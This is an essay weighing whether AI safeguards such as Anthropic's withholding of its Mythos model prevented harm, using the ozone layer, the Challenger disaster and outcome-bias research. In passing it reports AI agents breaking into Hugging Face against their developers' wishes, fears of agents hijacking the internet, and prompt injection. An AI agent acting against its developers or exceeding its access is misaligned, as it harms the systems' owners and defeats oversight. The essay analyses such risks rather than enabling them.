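The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called the project "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. He found something "fishy" in the data and objected that Anthropic wanted the public to trust results whose details it would not release.

In The Ringer, Brian Phillips argued that Anthropic had a financial interest in presenting Mythos as too dangerous to sell, because the claim advertised the company as it prepared to raise funds at a hoped-for valuation of $900 billion. He quoted Gary Marcus, who thought Mythos was only "incrementally better" than other recent models, and the linguist Emily Bender, who saw another unsubstantiated claim of power. Phillips also looked into Mozilla's 271 flaws. Most seemed low priority, though at least three were rated "high". Still, he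 thought Mozilla's praise was sincere, since Mozilla invests in start-ups to weaken the big AI companies and has no reason to flatter one of them.

Schneier and Anthropic disagree less than it seems. Anthropic conceded in May that many publicly available models could find large numbers of flaws, but claimed that Mythos was better at finding the most sophisticated ones and at turning flaws into working attacks. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, provided some outside evidence on attacks when it reported that Mythos was the first model to complete both of its simulated multistep cyberattacks. The simulations had no staff fighting back, so this is evidence of ability rather than of the damage a criminal would do. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, also supported Anthropic. In Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts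 rattled*, he called Glasswing "a big deal, and really necessary" and estimated that defenders had about six months before freely downloadable models caught up at finding bugs.

### What Anthropic released later

The public got a model of this class nine weeks after the announcement. On 9 June Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5, for everyone, came with safeguards that pass requests on some sensitive topics to a weaker model. This happens in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model*. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions and went to approved organisations, as the preview had. Around 200 organisations had access to the preview, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic introduces 'Claude Mythos 5' and 'Claude Fable 5'* (2026).

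The timing is awkward for Anthropic, which had written only a week earlier, on 2 June, that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release. Outsiders can't tell whether the work was nearly done by then or the company relaxed its standard once it had a product ready.

The US government later issued an export-control directive suspending all access to both models, but the suspension did not last. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) announced successors in September, with Fable 5.1 generally available. Another pair followed in November, according to Deutscher's *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with science, coding upgrades* (2026). The number of approved users of the less restricted versions has grown, and since October security professionals have been able to apply for three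 levels of access. Anthropic has never offered the less restricted versions to the general public.

### Averted or inflated

Anthropic's caution may have averted a real danger, or the company may have exaggerated the danger. Much of what happened in 2026 is consistent with either explanation.

| What happened | If the danger was real and averted | If the danger was inflated |
|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe involving Mythos became known | Expected | Expected |
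| Reviewers confirmed most of the flaws they checked | Expected | Somewhat surprising |
| Maintainers patched few of the open-source flaws | Surprising, unless withholding the model was enough | Expected |
| Anthropic released a safeguarded version after nine weeks | Expected if the safeguards were good | Expected |

The absence of a catastrophe is therefore almost no evidence here. The confirmed flaws are better evidence, and they count against the idea that Anthropic invented the danger. But Phillips also expected criminals with such a tool to steal money, since they have little reason to destroy the internet. A model can be excellent at finding flaws without making a disaster on the scale the AI laws address likely.

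The slow repairs make this view harder to defend. If thousands of serious flaws remained open when the public got Fable 5, patching cannot have prevented much by then. Withholding the model and restricting its successors might have prevented a lot, but only until someone else could offer criminals something similar. Anthropic expected many rivals to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months of June 2026, and feared that some would release them without safeguards. If that happened and attacks then rose sharply on unpatched software, while software that Glasswing partners had repaired held up much better, we would have good evidence that the danger was real and that the project reduced it. If little changed, the critics would seem to be right.

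### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy the high-altitude ozone that absorbs ultraviolet radiation from the sun. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 and later agreements largely stopped production of the gases, and the ozone layer did not collapse. In 2022, in a clear example of the preparedness paradox, the American commentator Matt Walsh pointed out that people no longer talked about the ozone hole or acid rain and suggested that neither had ever been worth worrying about.

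In *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009) simulated a world without the Montreal Protocol. They assumed that governments never regulated ozone-depleting substances and that production grew by 3% a year, doubling roughly every 23 years. Their computer model let chemistry, radiation and air movement affect one another. These interactions matter because ozone warms the upper atmosphere by absorbing sunlight, so losing it cools the air and changes the winds, which can speed up further losses.

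| Year | Result in the simulated world |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 17% of the world's ozone gone, compared with 1980 |
| 2058 | Ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics close to zero |
| 2060 | Sunburn-causing radiation more than doubled in summer at northern mid-latitudes |
| 2065 | 67% of the world's ozone gone |

In the simulation, the Antarctic ozone hole, which is seasonal in reality, became permanent, and large losses at the poles lasted all year. Ozone in the tropical lower stratosphere stayed constant until about 2053 and then collapsed within five years, because stronger upward winds had cooled the air enough to start the kind of chemistry that causes the Antarctic hole. Someone who measured ozone only in that layer would have seen no sign of trouble for some seventy years.

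A simulation is only as reliable as the model behind it, and this one was based on chemistry that scientists had tested in laboratories and observed in the atmosphere. The Antarctic ozone hole was especially useful because modellers could check their account against a real, partial version of the harm.

The other advantage was that scientists could measure an intermediate step between the treaty and the harm, the amount of CFC in the air. Concentrations of the main CFCs rose while factories made more of them, then levelled off and began to fall after the treaty. So people could learn whether the treaty was working without waiting to see whether a collapse happened. The treaty could have failed this test, and Richard Stolarski, one of the simulation's co-authors, told NASA Earth Observatory that he had not expected the protocol to work as well as it did.

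The weak point is the assumed 3% growth rate. Scientists can use physics to predict what the gases would have done, but not how much companies would have made without a treaty. Some producers might have switched to other gases anyway, which could plausibly have delayed the damage. The study establishes how much harm the treaty prevented if production would otherwise have grown at that rate.

AI has no equivalent of the chemistry that links CFCs to ozone loss. For Glasswing, the closest measure to the concentration of CFCs would be the number of serious flaws still open in important software, which nobody knows. In the hopeful scenario that Stamos described to Platformer, the number of flaws is huge but finite, so the count would fall as defenders fixed them, and they could eventually fix them all. In his pessimistic scenario, each new model finds kinds of flaws that nobody had imagined, so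 a falling count would mean little. Even with a reliable count, there is no tested way to estimate the probability of a billion-dollar attack from the number of open flaws.

A more practical measure would be to have trusted testers attack the same software with an unrestricted model before and after repairs, and count how many attacks succeed. A large drop would show that patching had reduced the danger from that model, but not how many criminals would otherwise have attempted attacks.

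### An argument that could excuse anything

The argument that a safeguard worked because nothing happened would justify any measure, even a useless one. If a government required every AI model to recite an oath of good conduct each day, then after a year without a catastrophe its ministers could cite the same record that Anthropic can. They could also use the preparedness paradox to dismiss their critics.

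Defenders of safeguards should accept that the absence of a catastrophe doesn't show that safeguards worked. The Montreal Protocol differs from the oath because people can explain the steps by which the treaty reduces harm, and they checked those steps. Confirmed flaws and actual repairs put Glasswing somewhere between the two. The evidence that the danger was real is closer to the treaty's than the evidence of how much the project reduced that danger. An oath takes almost no effort, so weak evidence might be enough to keep it, but withholding a useful model from millions of people requires a better case.

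### Whose success it would be

Even if the safeguards around Mythos averted a disaster, that would be poor evidence that regulation works. No law required Anthropic to withhold the model, and Platformer described the setting as barely regulated. The only binding intervention in this case, the export-control directive, came after the public release.

Supporters of regulation can reply that voluntary caution is fragile. Anthropic could afford to wait nine weeks, but a competitor short of money might not, and one careless release could undo much of what the careful companies had done. This is a good argument for a law that binds everybody, but it is not evidence that the present laws work and, if anything, implies that they have not.

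A better reply is that the prospect of regulation can change what companies do before any rule applies. A company that expects legislation has reason to behave well, both to shape the rules and to avoid stricter ones. This is plausible but hard to observe. In the case of Mythos, the visible influence was in the opposite direction. According to Engadget, Glasswing led the White House to rethink its policy on AI regulation.

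### The doomed rock climber

In *AI Safety*, the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne accept that AI is an existential danger but object that safeguards may make things worse precisely when they work. They imagine a climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. With chalk she will climb higher before she falls, so it is kinder to refuse.

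The AI version has four premises:

1. A safety failure will certainly occur.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to go.
3. With safeguards, we should expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. If we expect an action to make things go worse, we should not do it.

It follows that we should not provide safeguards. The paper defines "failure" as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, about 200 times the threshold in the American laws. But the same reasoning suggests that a long clean record is bad news, because the climber is still going up and has further to fall. Similarly, a levee stops small floods, so people come to think of the land behind it as safe and build there, and the flood that finally gets over it does far more damage.

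Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of reply. Optimists reject the first premise because they expect safety to improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that every safeguard depends on fallible people at some point, that near-perfect safety gets harder and harder to achieve while doing damage stays easy, and that even if safety and danger were evenly matched, a temporary lapse would eventually lead to disaster. Others challenge the second premise, hoping to limit the damage from a failure rather than prevent it, and the paper makes similar points against them. The third reply, which the paper calls holism, is that we should count the whole history and not only the first failure.

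The holists seem to have the stronger argument. Suppose that a failure in year 1 does one unit of damage, a failure in year 2 does two units, and so on, and that a safeguard cuts the chance of a failure from 20% a year to 10%. If the danger never ends, the safeguard delays the first failure from year five to year ten on average, so the expected damage rises from five units to ten, and the philosophers are right. If the danger lasts only ten years, however, the expected damage from the first failure falls slightly, from 3.4 units to 3.0, because the chance of avoiding failure altogether rises from 11% to 35%. If it lasts twenty years, the expected damage rises from 4.7 units to 6.4. On this way of counting, the case against safeguards depends on how long the danger lasts.

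If we count every failure and AI development continues after each one, the safeguard halves the expected damage each year, and so halves the total over any period. The argument against safeguards therefore works best if the first failure is also the last, for example because it shocks people into giving up AI. But the philosophers think it "somewhat naive" to expect even a large failure to end AI development for good, and a small one would be less likely to do so. They reply to some holists that if chalk is bad for one climb, it is bad for every climb. But an AI industry mostly keeps its models after an accident, unlike a climber, who has to start again from the ground after a fall.

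They also accept that the argument doesn't apply to sterilising surgical instruments, because clean instruments do not become more dangerous. They allow that bolting handles to the rock might be a good idea even though the climber would get higher, since she could also grab them as she fell. Repairing software seems more like adding handles than using chalk, because a stronger model can't exploit a flaw that Mozilla has removed from Firefox. The filters on Fable 5 are closer to chalk, because they allow Anthropic to sell a more powerful model sooner than it otherwise could, and they protect no one if a criminal gets round them.

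## The view that we have been lucky

If AI is dangerous and safeguards have done little about it, we have avoided catastrophe by luck. The arithmetic behind this view is sound, and the Space Shuttle program shows that capable people can run a serious risk for years while taking each success as reassurance. But people who hold this view rarely say what evidence would show that they are wrong.

### Who holds it

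Stuart Russell complained in February 2026 that governments let companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" (Fortune, 2026). Julie Guirado, who runs the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit critical of the technology industry, asked about Claude Mythos in Persuasion (2026), "Was catastrophe avoided, or merely delayed?" She had reason to ask because, a few weeks after Anthropic announced that it was withholding the model, it came out that unauthorised users had gained access to it.

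Guirado also thinks the rules are weak. She counts 73 AI laws that 27 American states passed in 2025, but no meaningful federal regulation. In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order against "excessive state regulation". Several federal bills were pending in September 2026, but Common Dreams expected no action on them before January 2027 because House members had gone home to campaign.

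Dario Amodei made a related point that month about the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. He wrote that a more capable group of agents, equally inclined to act against its developers' wishes, "could have caused catastrophic damage". If he is right, the agents' limited ability kept the damage down, and a later model may be more capable. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum by someone who works at an AI safety organisation, says "We got lucky", though the writer mostly means that people were lucky to get such a clear warning with so little harm.

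### How little luck it takes

In the earlier example, an annual risk of 5% left about an 86% chance of three years without a catastrophe. The chance of surviving one round of Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers is slightly lower, at 83%, and surviving gives a player no good reason to think the gun was empty.

Much higher risks fit the record badly. If the risk were 50% a year, three years without a catastrophe would have a probability of only one in eight, so anyone who believed in 2023 that the risk was that high should have lowered their estimate. The luck view remains plausible only for moderate risks, or for risks that have been small and are growing. If the annual risk was 1%, then 3%, then 9%, the probability of three years without a catastrophe would be 87%, almost the same as with a steady 5% risk, but if the risk tripled again, the next year would carry a 27% chance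 of catastrophe.

### Twenty-four safe returns

The Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The programme's previous 24 flights had all returned. The presidential inquiry, known as the Rogers Commission, traced the accident to a joint in the right booster rocket, where the seals failed to hold back hot gas.

Each booster was a stack of steel cases full of fuel. Two thin rubber rings, called O-rings, sealed each joint between the cases, the second as a backup for the first. Nobody expected hot gas to touch either ring. But NASA recovered the boosters from the sea after 23 of the 24 flights (they sank after the other flight), and engineers found that gas had eaten into a ring or blown past one on 12 flights. They found signs of heating on two more. Damage became more common over time, with erosion on one of the first nine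 flights and erosion or leakage on 11 of the next 15.

The Presidential Commission shows how NASA and Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, reacted to the damage.

| Flight | What engineers found | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd, November 1981 | First erosion of a ring, 0.053 inches deep | Not raised at the review before the next flight |
| 10th, February 1984 | Erosion in both boosters | Accepted, because calculations put the worst case at 0.090 inches and a ring had sealed in a test with 0.095 inches missing |
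| 15th, January 1985 | Soot past the main ring in both boosters; first heat damage to a backup ring | "Not desirable but is acceptable" |
| 17th, April 1985 | A main ring that had never sealed, eroded by 0.171 inches; the backup ring eroded too | A formal bar on launching, which the booster project's manager then waived six times in a row |

Each safe return made the next launch easier to approve, because similar damage was now within past experience. At the 1984 reviews, the supposed margin between the worst erosion expected and the erosion a ring could survive was about 5%. Lawrence Mulloy, the manager who waived the launch constraint, later defended a "wide margin" by comparing the worst erosion seen in that type of joint, 0.053 inches, with the 0.125 inches that a ring had survived in a test. The second figure is about 2.4 times the first, but Mulloy was treating the worst damage so far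 as the worst possible. On the 17th flight, erosion in a slightly different type of joint had already reached almost twice the calculated maximum.

One precaution seems to have made damage to the rings more common. Before each flight, technicians blew air into the joints to check that the rings would seal. NASA raised the pressure of this test because the putty protecting the rings could hide a leak. The stronger blast made holes in the putty, which let jets of hot gas reach the rings. In the joints around the rocket's nozzle, the share of flights with damage went from 12% to 56% and then to 88% as the pressure rose. Engineers at both organisations knew of the connection but kept the higher pressure to be sure the rings sealed.

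The undamaged flights contained useful information, but the managers left it out. On the night before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, they looked at the temperatures of only the damaged flights and saw no pattern. If they had included the others, they would have seen that the main joints had trouble on all four flights at 63°F or colder and on only three of the 20 at 66°F or warmer. Challenger's joints were at 31°F, and no earlier flight had launched with joints below 53°F. Thiokol's engineers opposed the launch, and the company first advised against it in writing, but its management reversed that advice. According to the Presidential Commission, the officials who made the final decision did not know about the written advice or the engineers' continuing opposition.

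NASA had reviews before every flight, a system for tracking problems, and the bar on launching. But a clerical error had marked the O-ring problem as closed days before the Challenger accident, and nobody invited a safety officer to the telephone conference about whether to launch. Before the accident, an outsider could have pointed to those procedures and 24 safe returns and reasonably concluded that the procedures worked.

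### One in a hundred or one in 100,000

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, wrote an appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, on what the flights could and could not show. He reported that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

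The 24 safe flights could hardly have settled this argument. They had a probability of about 79% if the engineers were right and nearly 100% if the managers were right, so the record favoured the managers by a likelihood ratio of less than 1.3. The loss of the 25th flight favoured the engineers by a ratio of 1,000.

Feynman looked for better evidence in the history of rockets. Of nearly 2,900 solid-fuel rocket flights, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. He thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature designs, and perhaps slightly below 1 in 100 with great care. Each Shuttle carried two such rockets, which doubled the risk. NASA replied that those flights were unmanned and that the probability of success on a manned flight was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

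He also attacked managers for claiming a safety factor of three when a ring had burned a third of the way to the point of failure. He compared this to a bridge in which a beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. The bridge is still standing, but the beam was never supposed to crack, so the designers have misunderstood something and can't know how deep the next crack will go.

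His examples from the Shuttle's main engines are less famous but just as relevant. Aviation regulators counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure. When NASA's engines developed cracks, officials proposed to count only blades that broke completely, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. Any clean record, including AI's after the Binance theft, depends on how failure is defined.

### How the damage became normal

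The Christian Science Monitor's *Panelist Feynman raps NASA* shows Feynman's anger in June 1986. He spoke of "warning after warning after warning" and thought NASA had either deliberately misled Congress and the public or lacked common sense.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent nearly a decade on the archives and interviews for *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). According to You On AI's *Diane Vaughan*, she rejected the story that managers knowingly did wrong. She described a series of individually reasonable decisions that slowly changed what counted as an acceptable risk, and called the process the normalization of deviance. Engineers find something the design did not allow for and analyse it. If they can find a reason why it is tolerable, the Shuttle flies. When it returns safely, they come to expect that damage. Next time they only have to explain how the new damage differs, so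 nobody ever has to decide whether to accept all of it at once.

The two accounts agree about the facts, and their difference matters most for deciding what to do. If Feynman is right about NASA's candour, honest managers would have helped a lot, but if Vaughan is right, honest managers could have made the same mistake, so the sincerity of the people who run an AI company is little comfort.

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, applies her idea to coding agents, programs that write and run software on a user's computer. Willison (2025) recommended an essay on the subject by the security researcher Johann Rehberger. A month later, in *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*, Willison (2026) forecast "a Challenger disaster" for coding agents within a year. He admitted that he lets them do almost anything on his machine, and each time nothing is wiped he thinks,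 "oh, it's fine".

The Shuttle programme repeated the pattern. Pieces of insulating foam came off the fuel tank on many flights and hit the spacecraft, although the design requirements forbade it. Because the Shuttles returned safely, managers began to treat the damage as routine repair work. In October 2002 a large piece struck one of the boosters, and NASA kept flying. Two flights later, after 87 safe flights since Challenger, foam punched a hole in Columbia's left wing. Columbia broke up on its return on 1 February 2003, killing all seven people on board.

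NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68, so the engineers' estimate was far closer than the managers'. But Thiokol was already working on a better seal in January 1986, and if NASA had fitted it before the next very cold launch, people might now cite the 24 safe returns as evidence that the design was sound and the engineers worried too much. Most arguments about luck, including those about nuclear close calls, are never settled, because the risk goes away or changes before anyone finds out how large it was.

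### What would count against luck

Any clean record is compatible with having been lucky, so people who say we have been lucky with AI should explain what they would expect to see if they were wrong. Willison is unusually honest about his failed predictions. He writes that every six months he predicts a headline-grabbing attack by prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that an AI system reads, "and every six months it doesn't happen". If he gave each prediction a 20% chance of coming true, five misses in a row would be unremarkable, with a probability of 33%. If he thought each was more likely than not, five misses would have a probability of about 3% at best, and he should have become much less confident. He doesn't give a number, so readers can't tell how much the misses should have lowered his confidence.

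Willison's Challenger forecast also shows how easily a vague prediction can come true. The Binance theft could count as a disaster in AI agent security, since the thieves used an internal AI tool. But the worst case he described was a worm spreading between programmers' computers through shared code, and that hasn't happened.

In September 2026, Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents could be capable of taking over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars. Because this fear was about what agents could do, the absence of such an attack in 2027 would not refute it, but tests of the agents' abilities in September 2027 might.

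Feynman suggested a better test: looking for near failures. If the true risk of losing a Shuttle were 1 in 100,000, the flights would all go smoothly. If it were much larger, troubles and near failures would appear within a reasonable number of flights, as they did. Similarly, if we have been lucky with AI, we should expect near misses, and more serious ones as models become more capable. People who hold this view should give it up if investigators look hard at several generations of stronger models and find fewer and milder incidents. The incidents of 2026 fit the view, but people who think AI is fairly safe can also explain them.

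### The disasters that did not follow

One objection is that investigators and sociologists studied Challenger because it exploded. Organisations often tolerate warning signs, and researchers rarely study the cases where no disaster follows. Vaughan's case study can therefore show how normalization leads to disaster, but not how often it does.

Some of the missing cases come from the Shuttle's own history. Its boosters were based on those of the Titan III, an Air Force rocket, and inspections of Titan test motors showed that gas routinely reached the O-ring through the putty, as it did in the Shuttle's boosters. By 1984 Titans had flown over a thousand such joints without a failure. The cracked turbine blades are another example. Feynman saw the same decline in standards there, but no Shuttle was ever lost to its main engines. NASA did work on the blades, though, and he thought a new design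 might already have cured the cracking, so people may have removed this danger.

Even if there were many forgotten cases in which organisations accepted a warning sign and avoided disaster, that would not mean they had been safe. If 100 organisations each took a 1-in-100 risk 24 times, about 79 of them would finish unharmed, despite having taken the same risk as the other 21. Sceptics and supporters of the view that we have been lucky both need the rate of disaster among all organisations that accepted a warning sign, but neither side seems to have it.

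Without that rate, the best one can do is ask whether people understood why the earlier cases ended well. Engineers had some reason to trust the Titan joint, because its insulation fitted tightly enough to keep out most of the gas and its ring was never meant to take the main force of the pressure. On the Shuttle, the rings took that force with only putty to protect them, and the engineer who pointed out the similarity to Titan warned that the Shuttle's joint was more likely to fail. NASA's managers nevertheless cited the Titan record in support of the Shuttle's joint.

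The sceptic's earlier argument from open-weight models is a version of this reply. Freethink's *The AI vibe shift*, written during the disappointment that followed GPT-5, adds that Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek released large models, many with very limited safety training by the American standards of 2023, without causing a great disaster. Those who think we have been lucky can again answer that the record of weaker models is little evidence of how stronger ones will behave, just as launches in warm weather were little evidence of how a launch at 31°F would go.

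This answer is fair, but people can give it every year, because each new model is more capable than any released before it. Before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers named the temperature below which they were worried about launching, 53°F. People who think we have been lucky with AI could likewise name an ability, such as breaking into well-defended companies without human help, and say how many years models with that ability would have to be freely available without a catastrophe before they changed their minds.

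## The view that rules should be judged by the risk they faced, not by results

Some people think a rule is good if its expected benefit exceeded its cost, given what people could know when they made it, and that its results are mostly the wrong thing to look at. Lawyers and economists call judging a rule this way ex ante, and judging it by its results ex post. By contrast, sceptics, supporters of safeguards and people who think we have been lucky all argue from what has happened so far.

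The idea goes back at least to 1662, when the French philosopher Antoine Arnauld complained that people blame those who acted as wisely as they could for harm that came about by chance. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) quotes him and the psychologist Ward Edwards, who argued that because every real decision is a bet, its quality "must depend on the stakes and the odds, not on the outcome".

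American courts apply a version of this view to accidents. In 1947 Judge Learned Hand wrote that a defendant is liable for not taking a precaution that would have cost less than the loss multiplied by its probability. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) explain in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* that judges and juries must use the probability as a reasonable person would have seen it before the accident, regardless of what they have learned since.

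### A good rule that looks wasted

Suppose a rule costs $1 billion a year and halves a 1% annual risk of a $1 trillion loss. It prevents an average loss of $5 billion a year (0.5% of $1 trillion), for a net gain of $4 billion. The figures are invented, but a legislature that believed them should pass the rule.

Without the rule, the chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. With it, the chance would be 0.995¹⁰, or about 95%. Of 100 decades with the rule in force, about 90 would have had no catastrophe even without it. The rule would prevent a catastrophe in about five more, and a catastrophe would happen despite the rule in the other five. People would therefore usually see $10 billion spent and no visible benefit, even in the decades when the rule prevented $1 trillion of damage. Over the 1,000 years, the rule would cost $1 trillion and prevent about $5 trillion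 of damage.

The estimates don't have to be precise. If the rule halves the risk, it is worth its cost as long as the risk was at least 0.2% a year, a fifth of the legislature's 1% estimate. Ten years without a catastrophe would do little to show which of those figures was right.

This way of judging does not always favour regulation. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% should expect a gain of only $500 million a year and reject the rule. The size of the loss matters just as much. If the rule prevented only losses of $1 billion, the threshold in the American laws, it would gain $5 million a year against its cost of $1 billion. The ex ante view relies on estimates instead of the record, which is a serious weakness for AI because nobody has a tested way to make those estimates.

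### How people rate decisions that turned out badly

Most people find it hard to ignore results even when they think they should. Outcome bias means rating a decision as better or worse because of how it turned out, although the person who made it could not have known the result. To test for it, researchers have to give people everything the decision-maker knew, including the odds. Otherwise people might reasonably infer from a bad result that the decision-maker had overlooked something.

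In the first of their five experiments, Baron and Hershey gave 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania 15 medical decisions to rate from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to operate. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when they read that the operation succeeded, and −0.05 when they read that the patient died. Over all the matched cases, the successful version scored 0.70 higher.

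The experimenters asked the last eight students whether the outcome should have counted. Seven said no and one was unsure, yet those seven still showed the bias. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcome, but all four had rated the successes higher.

In medical cases, people may suspect that the doctor knew more than the story tells, so the third experiment used gambles. The 40 participants were told that a fair roulette wheel decided the results. A man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his decision to gamble 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. Their ratings of the safe choice also depended on how the gamble would have turned out. They rated taking the $200 at 15.1 when they learned that the gamble would have lost, and 9.3 when they learned that it would have won.

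Taking a precaution is like taking the $200 instead of the gamble. The man in the experiment learned how the gamble would have turned out, so people could credit him with a narrow escape. But nobody learns how a year without an AI law would have turned out, so the law's supporters and critics can each assume the result they expected.

In the last experiment, 111 of Baron's students considered whether to let another student choose gambles for them. A red card from either of two decks would win them $20 each. One was an ordinary deck, half red and half black, and the other was a "mystery deck" of unknown proportions. In one version, the other student drew from the mystery deck first and then from the ordinary one. Switching was sensible if the first card was black but a mistake if it was red, because a red card is evidence that the mystery deck has more red cards. Yet people preferred the worse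 decision-maker because the student had won. After two wins, 13 people became more willing to let the student choose and one became less willing, while after two losses three became more willing and 12 less.

These were small samples of students. The best check is *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* by Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), which replicated the first experiment. The researchers registered their plan in advance and analysed answers from 692 people recruited online. Each person read one version of the heart case, so nobody could compare the good ending with the bad one. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a death. The gap was larger than in the original, but the change in design makes the two hard to compare. The researchers tested only one scenario. They also had no group that heard nothing about the result, so the gap could come from extra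 credit for success, extra blame for failure, or both.

Most people in the replication thought they should take the outcome into account. Their average answers were above 4 on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes), and only 44 answered below the midpoint. Those 44 still rated the successful decision higher, at 1.71 against 0.96 for the unsuccessful one. The others might say that they have a different standard rather than a bias. In this case their standard looks wrong, because they already knew that 8% of patients die, and one more death is no reason to revise that figure. But for most laws nobody knows the equivalent figure, so the defence is harder to dismiss.

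### The same precaution before and after a flood

Kamin and Rachlinski had 76 Stanford undergraduates listen to a half-hour recording, with slides, about a new drawbridge in Duluth. Ice or debris caught under the bridge could dam the river and cause a flood that would do $1 million of damage. An operator on duty through the winter could prevent this by raising the bridge, at a cost of $100,000 a year. By Hand's formula, the city should hire the operator if the annual chance of a flood was above 10%.

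Some students took part in a planning meeting before the winter and had to say whether the city should hire an operator. The others heard nearly the same evidence at a trial, after the city had declined to hire one and a flood had damaged a bakery. They had to decide whether the city had been negligent, given the information available when it made the choice.

Six of the 25 students at the planning meeting (24%) wanted the operator. At the trial, 29 of 51 (57%) found the city negligent for not hiring one. The judge had warned 25 of those 51 about hindsight and asked them to think of other ways events could have gone. This made no difference, with 14 of the 25 finding the city negligent, compared with 15 of the 26 who got no warning.

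The students at the trial also gave higher estimates of the chance of a flood, so this is mainly a case of hindsight bias, the tendency to think after an event that it was more predictable than it really was. Outcome bias is a different mistake, in which people rate a decision differently because of its result even when they know the odds, but the two would combine after a real disaster.

The study has limits. A trial encourages people to look for someone to blame, and the students decided without a jury's discussion. They may also have chosen a verdict first and then a probability to fit it. Those who wanted the operator or blamed the city put the chance of a flood at about 16% to 18% on average, and the rest at about 7%, whether they judged the risk in advance or in hindsight.

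The planning group may also have been wrong. Kamin and Rachlinski suggest that people may underestimate the chance of an event that has not happened yet, which they call a "foresight bias". The testimony gives the planning group only modest support. The river had reached dangerous levels in five of the past 60 years, or about 8%, though never as high as the new bridge, and a flood would normally have needed a blockage as well. Underestimating risk is a more serious concern with AI, because there is no comparable record to consult.

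### Credit for bad rules and blame for good ones

Outcome bias could make an AI law look better or worse than it is. Suppose that a second rule costs the same $1 billion a year as the first but does nothing, like the daily oath of good conduct. Ten years without a disaster would follow the useless rule about 90% of the time and the good one about 95%. Someone who judged rules only by whether a disaster followed would approve about nine in ten useless rules and reject about one in 20 good ones. Even a rule that doubled the risk to 2% a year would be followed by ten years without a disaster about 82% of the time. Precautions can raise risk, as NASA's higher-pressure leak test seems to have done with the Shuttle's joints.

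A legislature that passes no rule also has a 90% chance of a decade without a catastrophe, so voters who judged only by results would usually think doing nothing was wise.

People don't always undervalue precautions, however. In their second experiment, Baron and Hershey described a woman with a 5% chance of cancer. She and her physician had agreed to treat it at once only if the chance reached 20%. An X-ray would detect 80% of cancers but also raise a false alarm in 20% of healthy patients, so even a positive result would lift her chance to only about 17%. No result could justify treatment, and the X-ray had costs and dangers of its own. The physician should have skipped it, but 41 people, rating from −30 to 30, strongly preferred the useless test:

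| Physician's decision | Average rating if she had no cancer | Average rating if she had cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Did the useless test, which was negative | 16.8 | 11.2 |
| Skipped the test | −1.0 | −9.3 |

People gave lower ratings in both rows when the woman had cancer, which is outcome bias. But ratings differed more between the rows than between the columns. Most people evidently did not work out that the test was useless, and they rated a physician who did something far above one who correctly did nothing. Few voters could calculate how an AI law changes the risk of a catastrophe, so some useless laws might be popular whether or not one happened.

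It is therefore hard to predict how people will judge a law after several years without a catastrophe. Outcome bias suggests that they will give the law credit if they see the absence of catastrophe as a success. If they focus on its cost and see no benefit, they will call it a waste, as the preparedness paradox predicts. These experiments don't show which reaction is more common, because no participant had to rate an effective precaution whose benefit was invisible.

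### What a result can reveal

The case for ignoring results is strongest when everybody knows the odds, as in roulette, but legislators writing AI laws don't know them. *Hindsight Evidence*, an essay in the Columbia Law Review, argues that courts are too quick to call results irrelevant. Bad decisions lead to bad results more often than good decisions do, so a bad result is some evidence of a bad decision.

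The essay illustrates this with 200 decisions, half of them good and half bad. If 75% of the good ones turn out well and 75% of the bad ones turn out badly, a bad result should raise the probability that a decision was bad from 50% to 75%. With an AI law, good and bad results are much less equal as evidence, because a catastrophe should change beliefs about the law far more than years without one. Ignoring results would therefore discard almost no evidence in those years, but it would discard significant evidence after a catastrophe.

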